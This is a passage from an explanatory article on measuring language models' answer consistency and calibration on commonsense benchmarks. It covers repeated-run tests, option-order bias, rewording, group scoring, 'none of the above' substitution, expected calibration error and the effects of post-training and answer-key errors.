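| 1 or 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 33 |

The overall success rate was nearly the same in both rounds. Eleven of the 53 models (21%) were correct on the single call, and 106 of the 530 later answers (20%) were correct. Results for individual models changed much more. Perplexity's Sonar was correct on the single call and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single call and then correct six times out of ten.

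Scoring only the final choice can hide faulty reasoning. Sonar's one success rested on the argument that walking pollutes more than driving because a walker burns food that takes energy to produce.

The five models with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. However, ten correct answers are not enough to show that a model is reliable, because a model with a true success rate of 74% would get ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

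Wunderlich also asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said "drive". He concludes that GPT-5, which said "drive" in seven of ten runs, was about as reliable as the average person. But the survey asked each person only once, so it doesn't measure how consistently a person answers, as the repeated runs do for GPT-5. Someone who says "drive" today would probably say it again tomorrow.

The rest of the prompt can also change the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a version of the question 20 times under each of three prompts. When the prompt was only a short reasoning template called STAR, the model answered "drive" all 20 times, and 100 out of 100 times in a follow-up. When the same template was placed in each of two longer prompts like those companies use in products, the model answered "drive" 0 out of 20 times with one and 6 out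 of 20 with the other. Only two of those six replies also mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

The model gave the same answer on every run under two of the three prompts, but the two answers were opposite. A repeated-run test therefore measures the consistency of a model with a particular prompt, and an evaluator should use the prompt and settings that the model will have in deployment. These settings include sampling temperature. A model nearly always repeats its answer at a temperature of zero, so a test at zero is little evidence of how consistent the model will be at a higher temperature.

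Newer models still fail questions in this style. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as fuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, rejecting the plan 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had fooled a strong model, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

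Their results also show models contradicting themselves within a single reply. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went ahead with the plan anyway in 44.0% of cases, and rejected the plan in 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues later asked about the underlying fact without the task, models often answered correctly. They take this as evidence that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they ran the check on replies that had already identified the problem. It can't explain the replies that never identified it, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies.

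### Why consistency is not correctness

A model can be consistent because it is always right or because it always makes the same mistake, and consistency alone doesn't show which. On the car wash question, 33 of the 53 models gave the wrong answer in all ten runs, so they were perfectly consistent. Across all the models, two answers drawn from the same model's ten runs match 89% of the time on average, but only 20% of the answers are right.

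An evaluator can measure consistency without an answer key, because comparing a model's answers with one another requires only that the versions of the question mean the same thing. The evaluator can therefore use questions from real users, which come without gold answers, and doesn't have to worry about label noise.

Inconsistency also gives a lower bound on the error rate. If a question has one right answer and a model answers two equivalent versions differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. A model that changes its answer on 12% of questions must therefore be wrong at least 6% of the time, averaged over the two versions. The true error rate may be far higher, since the model can also be wrong on both versions. The bound does not hold for questions with two good answers, because a model can switch between them without making a mistake.

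Pairs whose answers should differ can also reveal inconsistency. Two Winograd twins have opposite answers, so a model that picks the trophy in both must have got one wrong, even if we don't know which. How often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question can also be used to measure its confidence.

### Option order in 2023

Multiple-choice questions add a source of inconsistency that has nothing to do with the subject. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models of 2023 on CommonsenseQA and on the exam sets ARC and MMLU. On MMLU, they moved every gold answer to the same position and measured accuracy again:

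| Model | Original order | Gold at A | Gold at B | Gold at C | Gold at D | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 27.0 |
| Falcon 40B (instruct) | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 30.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 13.3 |

Llama 30B trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points with the answer options in their original order, but beat it by 3 when the correct answer was always A. Llama 30B chose A for 34.6% of a sample in which A was correct 25% of the time, and D for only 15.8%. Each model's letter bias was similar across the benchmarks, but models trained on the same data were often biased toward different letters.

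A model that favors option A might prefer the letter or the first place in the list. To separate these explanations, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B could label the first option, and in another test removed them. For each letter, they calculated accuracy on the questions whose correct answer had that letter, and they measured bias as the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of the bias came from the letters. Place in the list mattered for some other models, with no clear pattern. Neither telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias.

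Their correction, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to its general liking for the letter multiplied by its belief in the option beside it. The method estimates the liking and divides it out:

1. Draw a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each sampled question once per option, moving every option along one place each time. Every option then appears once beside every letter.
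3. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over these rounds, convert the averages back to probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. The merits of the options cancel, because each letter has stood beside all of them, and only the liking for the letter remains.
4. Average the results over the sampled questions.
5. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the model's average liking for that letter, and take the highest result as the answer.

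Suppose a model answers a two-option question. With the sensible option at A, the model's odds of A to B are 6 to 1. After a swap puts the silly option at A, the odds are 3 to 8. Averaging the logarithms of these odds, which is equivalent to taking their geometric mean, √(6 × 3/8) = 1.5, cancels the effect of the options' content. The model's bias towards A is therefore 1.5 to 1, or 60% to 40%. If the model then gives A 55% and B 45% on a new question, dividing by the bias gives 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 for A and 0.45/0.40 = 1.13 for B, so the corrected answer is B.

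With a 5% sample, PriDe uses an average of 1.2 prompts per question on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. Rotating the options for every question would take 5 prompts each, and trying every possible order would take 120. Even with so few prompts, PriDe reduced the bias and usually raised accuracy slightly. It requires the model's probabilities, which the GPT-3.5 Turbo service didn't return, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers.

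The uncorrected spread is more useful for judging reliability. PriDe corrects a benchmark score, but someone who types four choices into a chatbot gets an answer that reflects the model's preferences as well as its knowledge.

### Option order in 2026

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on eight newer models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. They moved the correct answers of about 14,000 English MMLU questions to each position in turn, and did the same for 1,425 questions in each of four other languages. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst positions for four of the models. All of them ran without their built-in reasoning modes, but the prompt asked for step-by-step working in every column except the first.

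| Model | English, direct answer | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

In English, the large models are nearly stable, especially when they write out their working, although GPT-5.2's gap rose to 8.1 points when the prompt included five solved examples with working. Some gaps in other languages are larger than the English results would suggest, such as GPT-5.2's 20.8 points in Chinese. Gaps of two or three points in those languages may be mostly due to chance, because the samples are smaller.

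Solved examples can create a bias. Five examples with direct answers raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English from 15.3 to 56.9 points. Evaluators who use examples should at least spread the correct answers evenly across the letters.

Built-in reasoning reduced the gap further for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4's gap was already so small that it had little room to improve. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are nearly immune to position bias, but they tested reasoning modes only on these two models, both from one developer.

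MMLU is an exam, not a test of common sense, so these results don't show how consistent the same models are on CommonsenseQA or HellaSwag. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model gives the same answer to each question, because the model can miss different questions at each position and still get the same total, as in the example with 90% under both orders.

### Rewording

An evaluator should run the original questions at least twice before rewording them, to measure how often the answers change when the wording stays the same. If 5% of the answers differ between two identical runs and 9% differ between the original and a reworded version, the new wording accounts for about four of the nine points.

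Gevers and colleagues built WinoWhat by rewording WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions so that the blank comes at the end of each sentence. Five language models proposed new sentences, and people chose the best one for each question and corrected 433 of the chosen sentences. They also dropped 82 questions that broke the rules for Winograd schemas. Three readers checked a sample of 100 new sentences, and all three accepted 85 of them.

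All ten models in the main comparison scored lower on the new wording, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, Gemma 2 9B from 74% to 68% and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%. By the earlier formula, Llama 2 70B could have answered between 48% and 70% of the questions correctly in both versions, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers changed.

Wording is only part of the explanation, because the scoring also changed. On the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues could score the words after the blank, which are the same for both names. With the blank at the end, they had to score the names themselves, which gives common or short names an advantage. To measure the effect of wording alone, they would have needed to score both versions the same way.

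Memorisation might also explain the drop if the models had seen the original sentences. Gevers and colleagues found only 22 of the validation questions in the public training text of the first Llama models, and those models didn't do significantly better on those 22. The case for memorisation is stronger for the older Winograd schemas, because the same text contains 58.2% of them. When Gevers and colleagues reworded 100 of the schemas, the ten models lost 24 points on average, compared with 9 points on both the WinoGrande validation set and a set of 100 WinoGrande test questions whose answers have never been public.

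*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Language models beat older systems on the standard tests but often failed after slight changes to the context that wouldn't trouble a person.

### Translating

Translation changes a question more than rewording does, but the answers to most questions about physical facts should stay the same. Tang translated the 100 trick questions into Chinese, adapting cultural references where necessary, and average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.0%. Six of the eight models did worse, and GPT-5.4's reasoning version fell the most, from 74.0% to 65.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 77.3% to 83.3%. With 100 questions, most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

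GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning scored 70.7% in both languages. It may have answered the same questions correctly in each language, or it may have answered as few as 41% of all questions correctly in both. Measuring consistency requires comparing the answers question by question, which the published totals don't allow.

### Seven variants of one question

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*, who are a different team from the one that studied option order, wrote seven variants of each of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen-Max model drafted them, and human reviewers kept 11,200 of 24,260. One original describes a woman who walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole, and the correct ending is that she lifts the weight over her head. The variants are:

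- a restatement of the scene and the correct ending in other words
- the ending first, with a question about what came before
- a question about why she did it
- the sentences in the wrong order, for the model to sort
- a changed scene, in which she decides not to lift the barbell, so that another ending becomes correct
- a negated question about what she will *not* do
- a scene that makes all four endings unsuitable, with "none of the above" as a fifth option

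Only the restatement should leave the answer unchanged. The changed scene, the negation and the missing answer test whether a model changes its answer when a different one becomes correct, and the other variants test the same knowledge in a different way. The table shows the average results in both languages. "Both" is the share of variants for which a model answered both the variant and the original question correctly.

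| | Originals | Variants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4% | 51.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.1% | 45.0% | 31.7% |

People found the variants no harder than the originals, but all 41 models did worse on them. Whether a model answered the original question correctly also predicted little about its answers to the variants. GPT-4o got 77% of the variants right when it had answered the original correctly (69.3/90.0), and 68% when it had not.

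The published human figure for "both" can't be right, because people who score 96.0% on one set and 96.9% on the other must be right on both at least 92.9% of the time. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the comparison with the models.

Models handled restatements, causes and sentence order well. The negated questions were by far the hardest, with an average accuracy of 9.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. A score this far below chance means the models kept choosing a particular wrong answer, and the original correct ending was still among the options.

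Some of this failure probably comes from the scoring. The researchers scored open models by comparing how likely each ending was as text. People often write "will not" before an action that a reader expects, so "The lady will not lift the weight" is a natural sentence, while the gold ending, "swings and lands in her arms", is odd. The same ending is the gold answer in the published example of a changed scene, where "pulls the barbell forward" seems at least as sensible. People's high scores suggest that most variants are clear, but an evaluator should read the ones that the models missed before counting them as failures.

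### Scoring twins together

Winograd twins are the cleanest test of whether a model changes its answer when it should, but researchers usually score each sentence separately, which loses that advantage. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed group scoring in *Back to Square One*. It gives a group of related questions the lowest score of any question in the group, so a model earns a point for a pair of twins only if it gets both right. This lowers the expected score from random guessing from 50% to 25%.

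Group scoring lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a strong model of the time, which had been trained on WinoGrande. On the Winograd schemas, its accuracy was 89.7% by sentence and 79.4% by pair. On WinoGrande, it was 71.5% by sentence and 58.5% by pair.

The Winograd percentages fit 244 correct sentences out of 272 and 108 correct pairs out of 136. That makes 28 wrong sentences in 28 failed pairs, so RoBERTa got exactly one sentence wrong in each failed pair. It therefore chose the same referent in both sentences, even though the word that differs between them should have changed its answer. If it had guessed at random on the pairs it couldn't solve, it would have gotten both sentences wrong in about nine of the 28.

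On WinoGrande, the drop from 71.5% by sentence to 58.5% by pair is less informative, though it looks just as serious. A model that could solve 43% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 71.5% by sentence and 57% by pair. Any model that guesses on some pairs will score lower when a test requires two right answers, so an evaluator should compare the pair score with what guessing would produce, not with the accuracy on single sentences.

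Group scoring doesn't catch every shortcut. Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidate answers from the Winograd sentences, leaving fragments that a person couldn't answer, such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa still got both sentences right in 40.4% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so some pairs contain clues to the answer in both sentences.

The same scoring works for true and false statements. The benchmark *COM2SENSE* (2021) has about 4,000 pairs of similar statements, one true and one false. The best models of 2021 judged about 71% of the statements correctly, but judged both statements correctly in only about 51% of the pairs. That is close to 0.71 × 0.71, as expected if a model's success on one statement were independent of its success on the other.

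Larger groups produce lower scores, so scores are comparable only between groups of the same size. For example, UNICORN's group score in the CommonsenseQA 2.0 experiment is very low partly because the model had to answer several variants correctly in each group.

### Removing the right answer

A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question correctly by choosing the best option without checking that it is right. Researchers test for this by replacing an option with "none of the above".

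*None of the Others* (2025) replaces the correct option to separate reasoning from memorisation. A model that has memorised the correct answer, or recognises it by its style, no longer finds it in the list and has to reject each of the other options.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaces a random option with "none of the above". In a question with four options, this removes the right answer a quarter of the time, so a model can't learn that "none of the above" is always correct. Across six benchmarks, 18 open models lost 12.1 points on average. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the loss on the three MMLU datasets where Elhady and colleagues tried it.

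That average mixes questions whose answer should change with questions whose answer should stay the same. If each question has four options and the whole loss came from questions that no longer include their right answer, accuracy on those questions would have dropped by about 48 points. Evaluators should report the two groups separately.

Chizhov and colleagues included the test in BenCheck and always replaced the right option. They report how many of Gemma 3 12B's answers moved to "none of the above":

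| Benchmark | Of the answers that had been right | Of the answers that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6% | 32% |
| WinoGrande | 5% | 29% |
| PIQA | 8% | 24% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 6% | 28% |

Gemma answered 86.4% of the PIQA questions correctly. When the right solution was replaced with "none of the above", Gemma chose that option for 8% of the questions it had answered correctly and 24% of those it had missed, or about 10% overall. Guessing between the two options would give 50%. On about 92% of the questions it had answered correctly, Gemma chose the wrong solution it had previously rejected.

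Chizhov and colleagues suggest that some of the wrong options may be acceptable answers, and that a switch from a wrong answer to "none of the above" may point to a faulty gold answer. Such switches may also occur because models often have low confidence on questions they miss, which may make them more likely to reject every option. The scoring method can also affect the result, because log-likelihood scoring compares the probability of the text "none of the above" with that of a normal sentence ending.

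The test suits some benchmarks better than others. If a tin can is the only choice for an outdoor pillow, the correct answer is that none of the options works. But many commonsense questions ask for the best answer, and the second best may be good enough. If "bridge" is removed from the options for the question about watching water fall without getting wet, "valley" is a reasonable reply, since a person can see a waterfall from a valley and stay dry. Before counting such an answer as a failure, an evaluator should have people answer the altered question too.

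## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

People can't check every answer a model gives, so it helps to know which ones are likely to be wrong. They can use the model's confidence figures to identify these answers, but only if the model is well calibrated. To test calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence figure and a gold answer for every question.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

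Evaluators can measure a model's confidence as the probability it gives to its chosen option, divided by the total probability of all the options. They divide because some probability always goes to text that isn't an option. In the invented example about seeing water fall without getting wet, the letter B had a probability of 0.55 and the five letters together had 0.96, so the confidence is 0.55/0.96, or 57%. Evaluators can also ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the confidence.

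Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage depends on the wording of the prompt. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that, on the trivia questions in *TriviaQA*, switching between equivalent prompts moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold for 4.0% to 9.1% of answers.

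A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) draws ten answers at a sampling temperature of 1. If the most common answer appears six times, the confidence is 60%. This requires ten runs per question but no access to the model's probabilities.

### Voting among repeated answers

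The agreement method grew out of a technique for raising accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave models solved examples with written reasoning, drew 40 replies to each question, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to converge on one answer and mistakes to scatter. On CommonsenseQA, voting helped every model:

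| Model | Single answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| LaMDA 137B | 57.9% | 63.1% |
| PaLM 540B | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 46.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 79.0% | 81.5% |

Voting across runs improved the two strongest models by only 1.7 and 2.5 points on CommonsenseQA, compared with 17.9 points each on school mathematics. The small gains suggest that most of these models' CommonsenseQA errors were the same on every run, which voting can't fix.

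Wang and colleagues also proposed using the level of agreement as a sign of uncertainty. They showed that it tracked accuracy on the school mathematics problems but didn't report the same check for CommonsenseQA. The method is unreliable when a model keeps making the same mistake. Most models gave the same wrong answer to the car wash question in all ten runs, so the method would have assigned those answers 100% confidence.

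Later studies found the same weakness. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, agreement among three extra answers was the weakest confidence signal for both models tested. All three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 265,000 answers to graduate science questions and competition mathematics problems and found that agreement was a positive but weak sign of correctness, least dependable for an overconfident frontier model.

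### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions, and every answer in a band has the same confidence:

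| Band | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 95% | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| Middle | 25 | 75% | 15 | 60% | 15 points |
| Low | 15 | 45% | 6 | 40% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.15 × 5 = 7.5 points. The model is overconfident in every band, so the ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (82.5%) and its accuracy (75%). If the model had been underconfident in one band, the gaps would have partly cancelled in the averages but not in the ECE.

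A low ECE doesn't make a confidence figure useful, since a model that gave 75% confidence to all 100 answers and got 75 of them right would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises such uniform confidence. Lower scores are better, and the model in the table scores 0.158, compared with 0.188 for the one that always gives 75%.

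Chance also adds to the expected calibration error (ECE). If CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions are sorted by the model's confidence and split into ten equal groups, each group has about 122 answers, so its measured accuracy can easily be a few points too high or too low. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore typically have an ECE of about 2 points.

### Letting a model abstain

Confidence figures are most useful when a model can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and accuracy at a given coverage is the share of those answers that are right. An evaluator calculates it by keeping the most confident answers first. The same 100 answers give:

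| Bands answered | Coverage | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 54 of 60 | 90.0% |
| High and middle | 85% | 69 of 85 | 81.2% |
| All | 100% | 75 of 100 | 75.0% |

These accuracies depend only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving every figure would change the ECE but not this table. The AUROC is a common measure of how good the order is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal, 1 for a perfect one and 0.76 for this model.

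Calibration matters when someone has to set a confidence threshold for answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a right answer 1 − *τ* points, a wrong one −*τ* and an abstention zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *τ*. With *τ* at 0.7, the model in the example would answer the middle band, because its confidence there is 75%. But only 60% of those answers are right, so answering them lowers its average score from 0.12 to 0.095 points per question.

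The best confidence signal may differ between benchmarks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested the small model Qwen-7B at 80% coverage. On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, 36.9% of the answers were wrong when the average log-likelihood per token served as confidence, and 27.1% were wrong when the model checked its own answers instead. On TruthfulQA, the total log-likelihood gave the lowest error rate of the three signals, at 37.5%, compared with 39.5% for self-checking and 44.4% for the average log-likelihood.

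### Early results

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested T5, a Google language model, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering. On seven multiple-choice datasets, including CommonsenseQA, PIQA and WinoGrande, UnifiedQA had an accuracy of 72.7% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.3 points. The ECE calculation sorted every answer option into confidence bands, not just the chosen one. Most wrong options correctly get a probability near zero, so this method probably gives a lower ECE than counting only the chosen option.

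The wording of the answers affected their probabilities considerably. In one question, Addison practises for months for a driving test, and the gold answer is that Addison is "devoted". The model gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and the synonym "dedicated" 0.94. Summing the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option improved calibration.

Temperature scaling divides the log-probabilities of the options by a constant *T*, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The chosen option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Together with further training on the options, temperature scaling reduced UnifiedQA's expected calibration error (ECE) from 13.3 to 5.1 points.

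In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered answer options, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, though the tests did not include CommonsenseQA. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, and it got worse when "none of the above" replaced an option.

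These were base models. Kadavath and colleagues also tried a model further trained on human preferences, which seemed very poorly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests, but they warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that temperature could not correct.

### CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag in 2026

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured the calibration of five open models, using the probability of the chosen option. The first three columns of results are for CommonsenseQA:

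| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC | HellaSwag ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 19.6 | 0.80 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.1% | 12.4 | 0.85 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7% | 29.5 | 0.76 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.7% | 20.0 | 0.82 | 18.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 81.8% | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.6 |

For every model except GLM-4, accuracy and ECE add up to between 97% and 99% on both benchmarks. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, that sum is its average confidence. These four models seem to be about 98% confident on average whether they get 63% or 87% of the questions right, so their ECE is close to their error rate. GLM-4's ECE of 2.5 points on CommonsenseQA is about what chance alone would produce.

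The AUROC figures are better, so wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Much of this difference depends on dividing by the total for all the options. Without that step, Gemma 3 12B's AUROC on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.82 to 0.55, which is close to chance.

The calibration of flagship models usually has to be measured from the confidence percentages they state. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them this way and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Everyday questions are easy for flagship models, so these models may well be underconfident on them.

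### What post-training does

Post-training, which turns a base model into a product, usually makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Putting the questions in the chat format that users see added another 2.7 points to the ECE.

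The training method affects calibration. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model questions with their correct answers and penalises it by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Reinforcement learning lets the model answer and rewards it if it is right. Suppose that, for some type of question, B is right 60% of the time and C 40%. The average supervised penalty is lowest when the model gives B 60% and C 40%, which is calibrated. Under reinforcement learning with one point per right answer, a model that answers in those proportions averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points per question, while one that always picks B averages 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of B towards 100%.

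Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 CommonsenseQA questions. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE in points:

| Model | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement | Modified reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.5%, 29.9 | 68.6%, 7.4 | 73.7%, 24.4 | 73.7%, 16.0 |
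| Qwen3 4B | 77.0%, 21.0 | 79.1%, 8.8 | 81.8%, 17.0 | 79.2%, 12.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5%, 16.8 | 81.3%, 6.0 | 83.8%, 14.8 | 82.4%, 10.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy the most but left the models about 98% confident, so their expected calibration error (ECE) fell only because they made fewer errors. A modified version of reinforcement learning adds a term that pushes the probabilities towards an even spread whenever the model is wrong. It kept part of the accuracy gain and reduced the ECE further, though not as far as supervised training did.

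Xie and colleagues got a similar result. On CommonsenseQA, supervised training reduced Qwen3 4B's ECE from 19.6 to 1.4 points, while reinforcement learning left it at 18.9. They trained and tested on questions from the same benchmarks, so part of what the model learned may be how often its answers match these answer keys.

A model with confidence figures close to 0 or 1 is also hard to control with a confidence threshold. Xie and colleagues let Qwen3 4B look up a TriviaQA question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31%. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

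### What long reasoning does

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its final letter is almost no guide to whether the answer is right. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 replies to each CommonsenseQA question from the three Qwen3 models. In 98% to nearly 100% of the replies, the final letter had a probability above 0.99.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different letter. The model switched to that letter in 92% to 99% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1. The final letter only copies the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer. To measure a reasoning model's confidence, an evaluator should use stated percentages or repeated samples instead of the letter's probability.

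Studies of stated confidence have found conflicting effects of longer reasoning. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge how confident experts were in statements about climate science. As the model's reasoning limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence rose from 6 to 21.3 points. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of OpenAI's o3-mini by 7 points and that of a Claude model by 2.

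By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used problems with several solutions and found that models with long reasoning became less confident as the problems got harder, while those with short reasoning stayed overconfident. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that supervised training on reasoning made calibration worse on factual questions and that reinforcement learning partly restored it. This seems to contradict the Qwen3 results, but those concern the probability a model assigns to an option, while these concern a percentage it states, and the same training can affect the two differently. None of these tasks closely resembles CommonsenseQA, so the effect of long reasoning on stated confidence in answers to everyday questions is still unclear.

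### How a faulty key spoils the measurement

Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a work on medical images, that errors in the answer key change a model's measured accuracy but not its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore look overconfident. Suppose 10% of the key's answers to five-option questions are wrong. By the label-noise formula given earlier, a model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time matches the key on 85.6% of questions, so it looks overconfident by 9.4 points.

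The distortion is largest at high confidence. A well-calibrated model's answers at 60% confidence would match the key 55% of the time, while its answers at 20% confidence would match it 20% of the time. A model that was right 95% of the time but only 85.6% confident would look calibrated. Fitting a temperature to this key would make a well-calibrated model underconfident, and Penso found that temperature scaling on faulty labels could leave a model worse calibrated than before.

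Penso's remedy is to correct the accuracy of each band before comparing it with the confidence:

corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy − *e*/(*k* − 1)) / (1 − *e* − *e*/(*k* − 1))

This is the label-noise formula solved for the true accuracy, where *e* is the share of wrong gold answers and *k* the number of options. In the example, (0.856 − 0.025)/(0.9 − 0.025) recovers 95%. The correction again requires a precise figure for *e*. It also assumes the same error rate in every band, but faulty questions may well be more common where models are less confident. Calculating the ECE on audited questions avoids both problems.

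If 10% of CommonsenseQA's gold answers were wrong, which is a high but possible figure, the correction would put Qwen3 30B's true accuracy in the 2026 results at about 94% and its overconfidence at about 3 points instead of 12. At 5%, its overconfidence would be about 8 points. Gemma 3 4B would still be overconfident by about 22 points even at 10%, so wrong gold answers can explain much of Qwen3 30B's apparent overconfidence but little of Gemma 3 4B's.

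### Whether calibration carries over to other tasks

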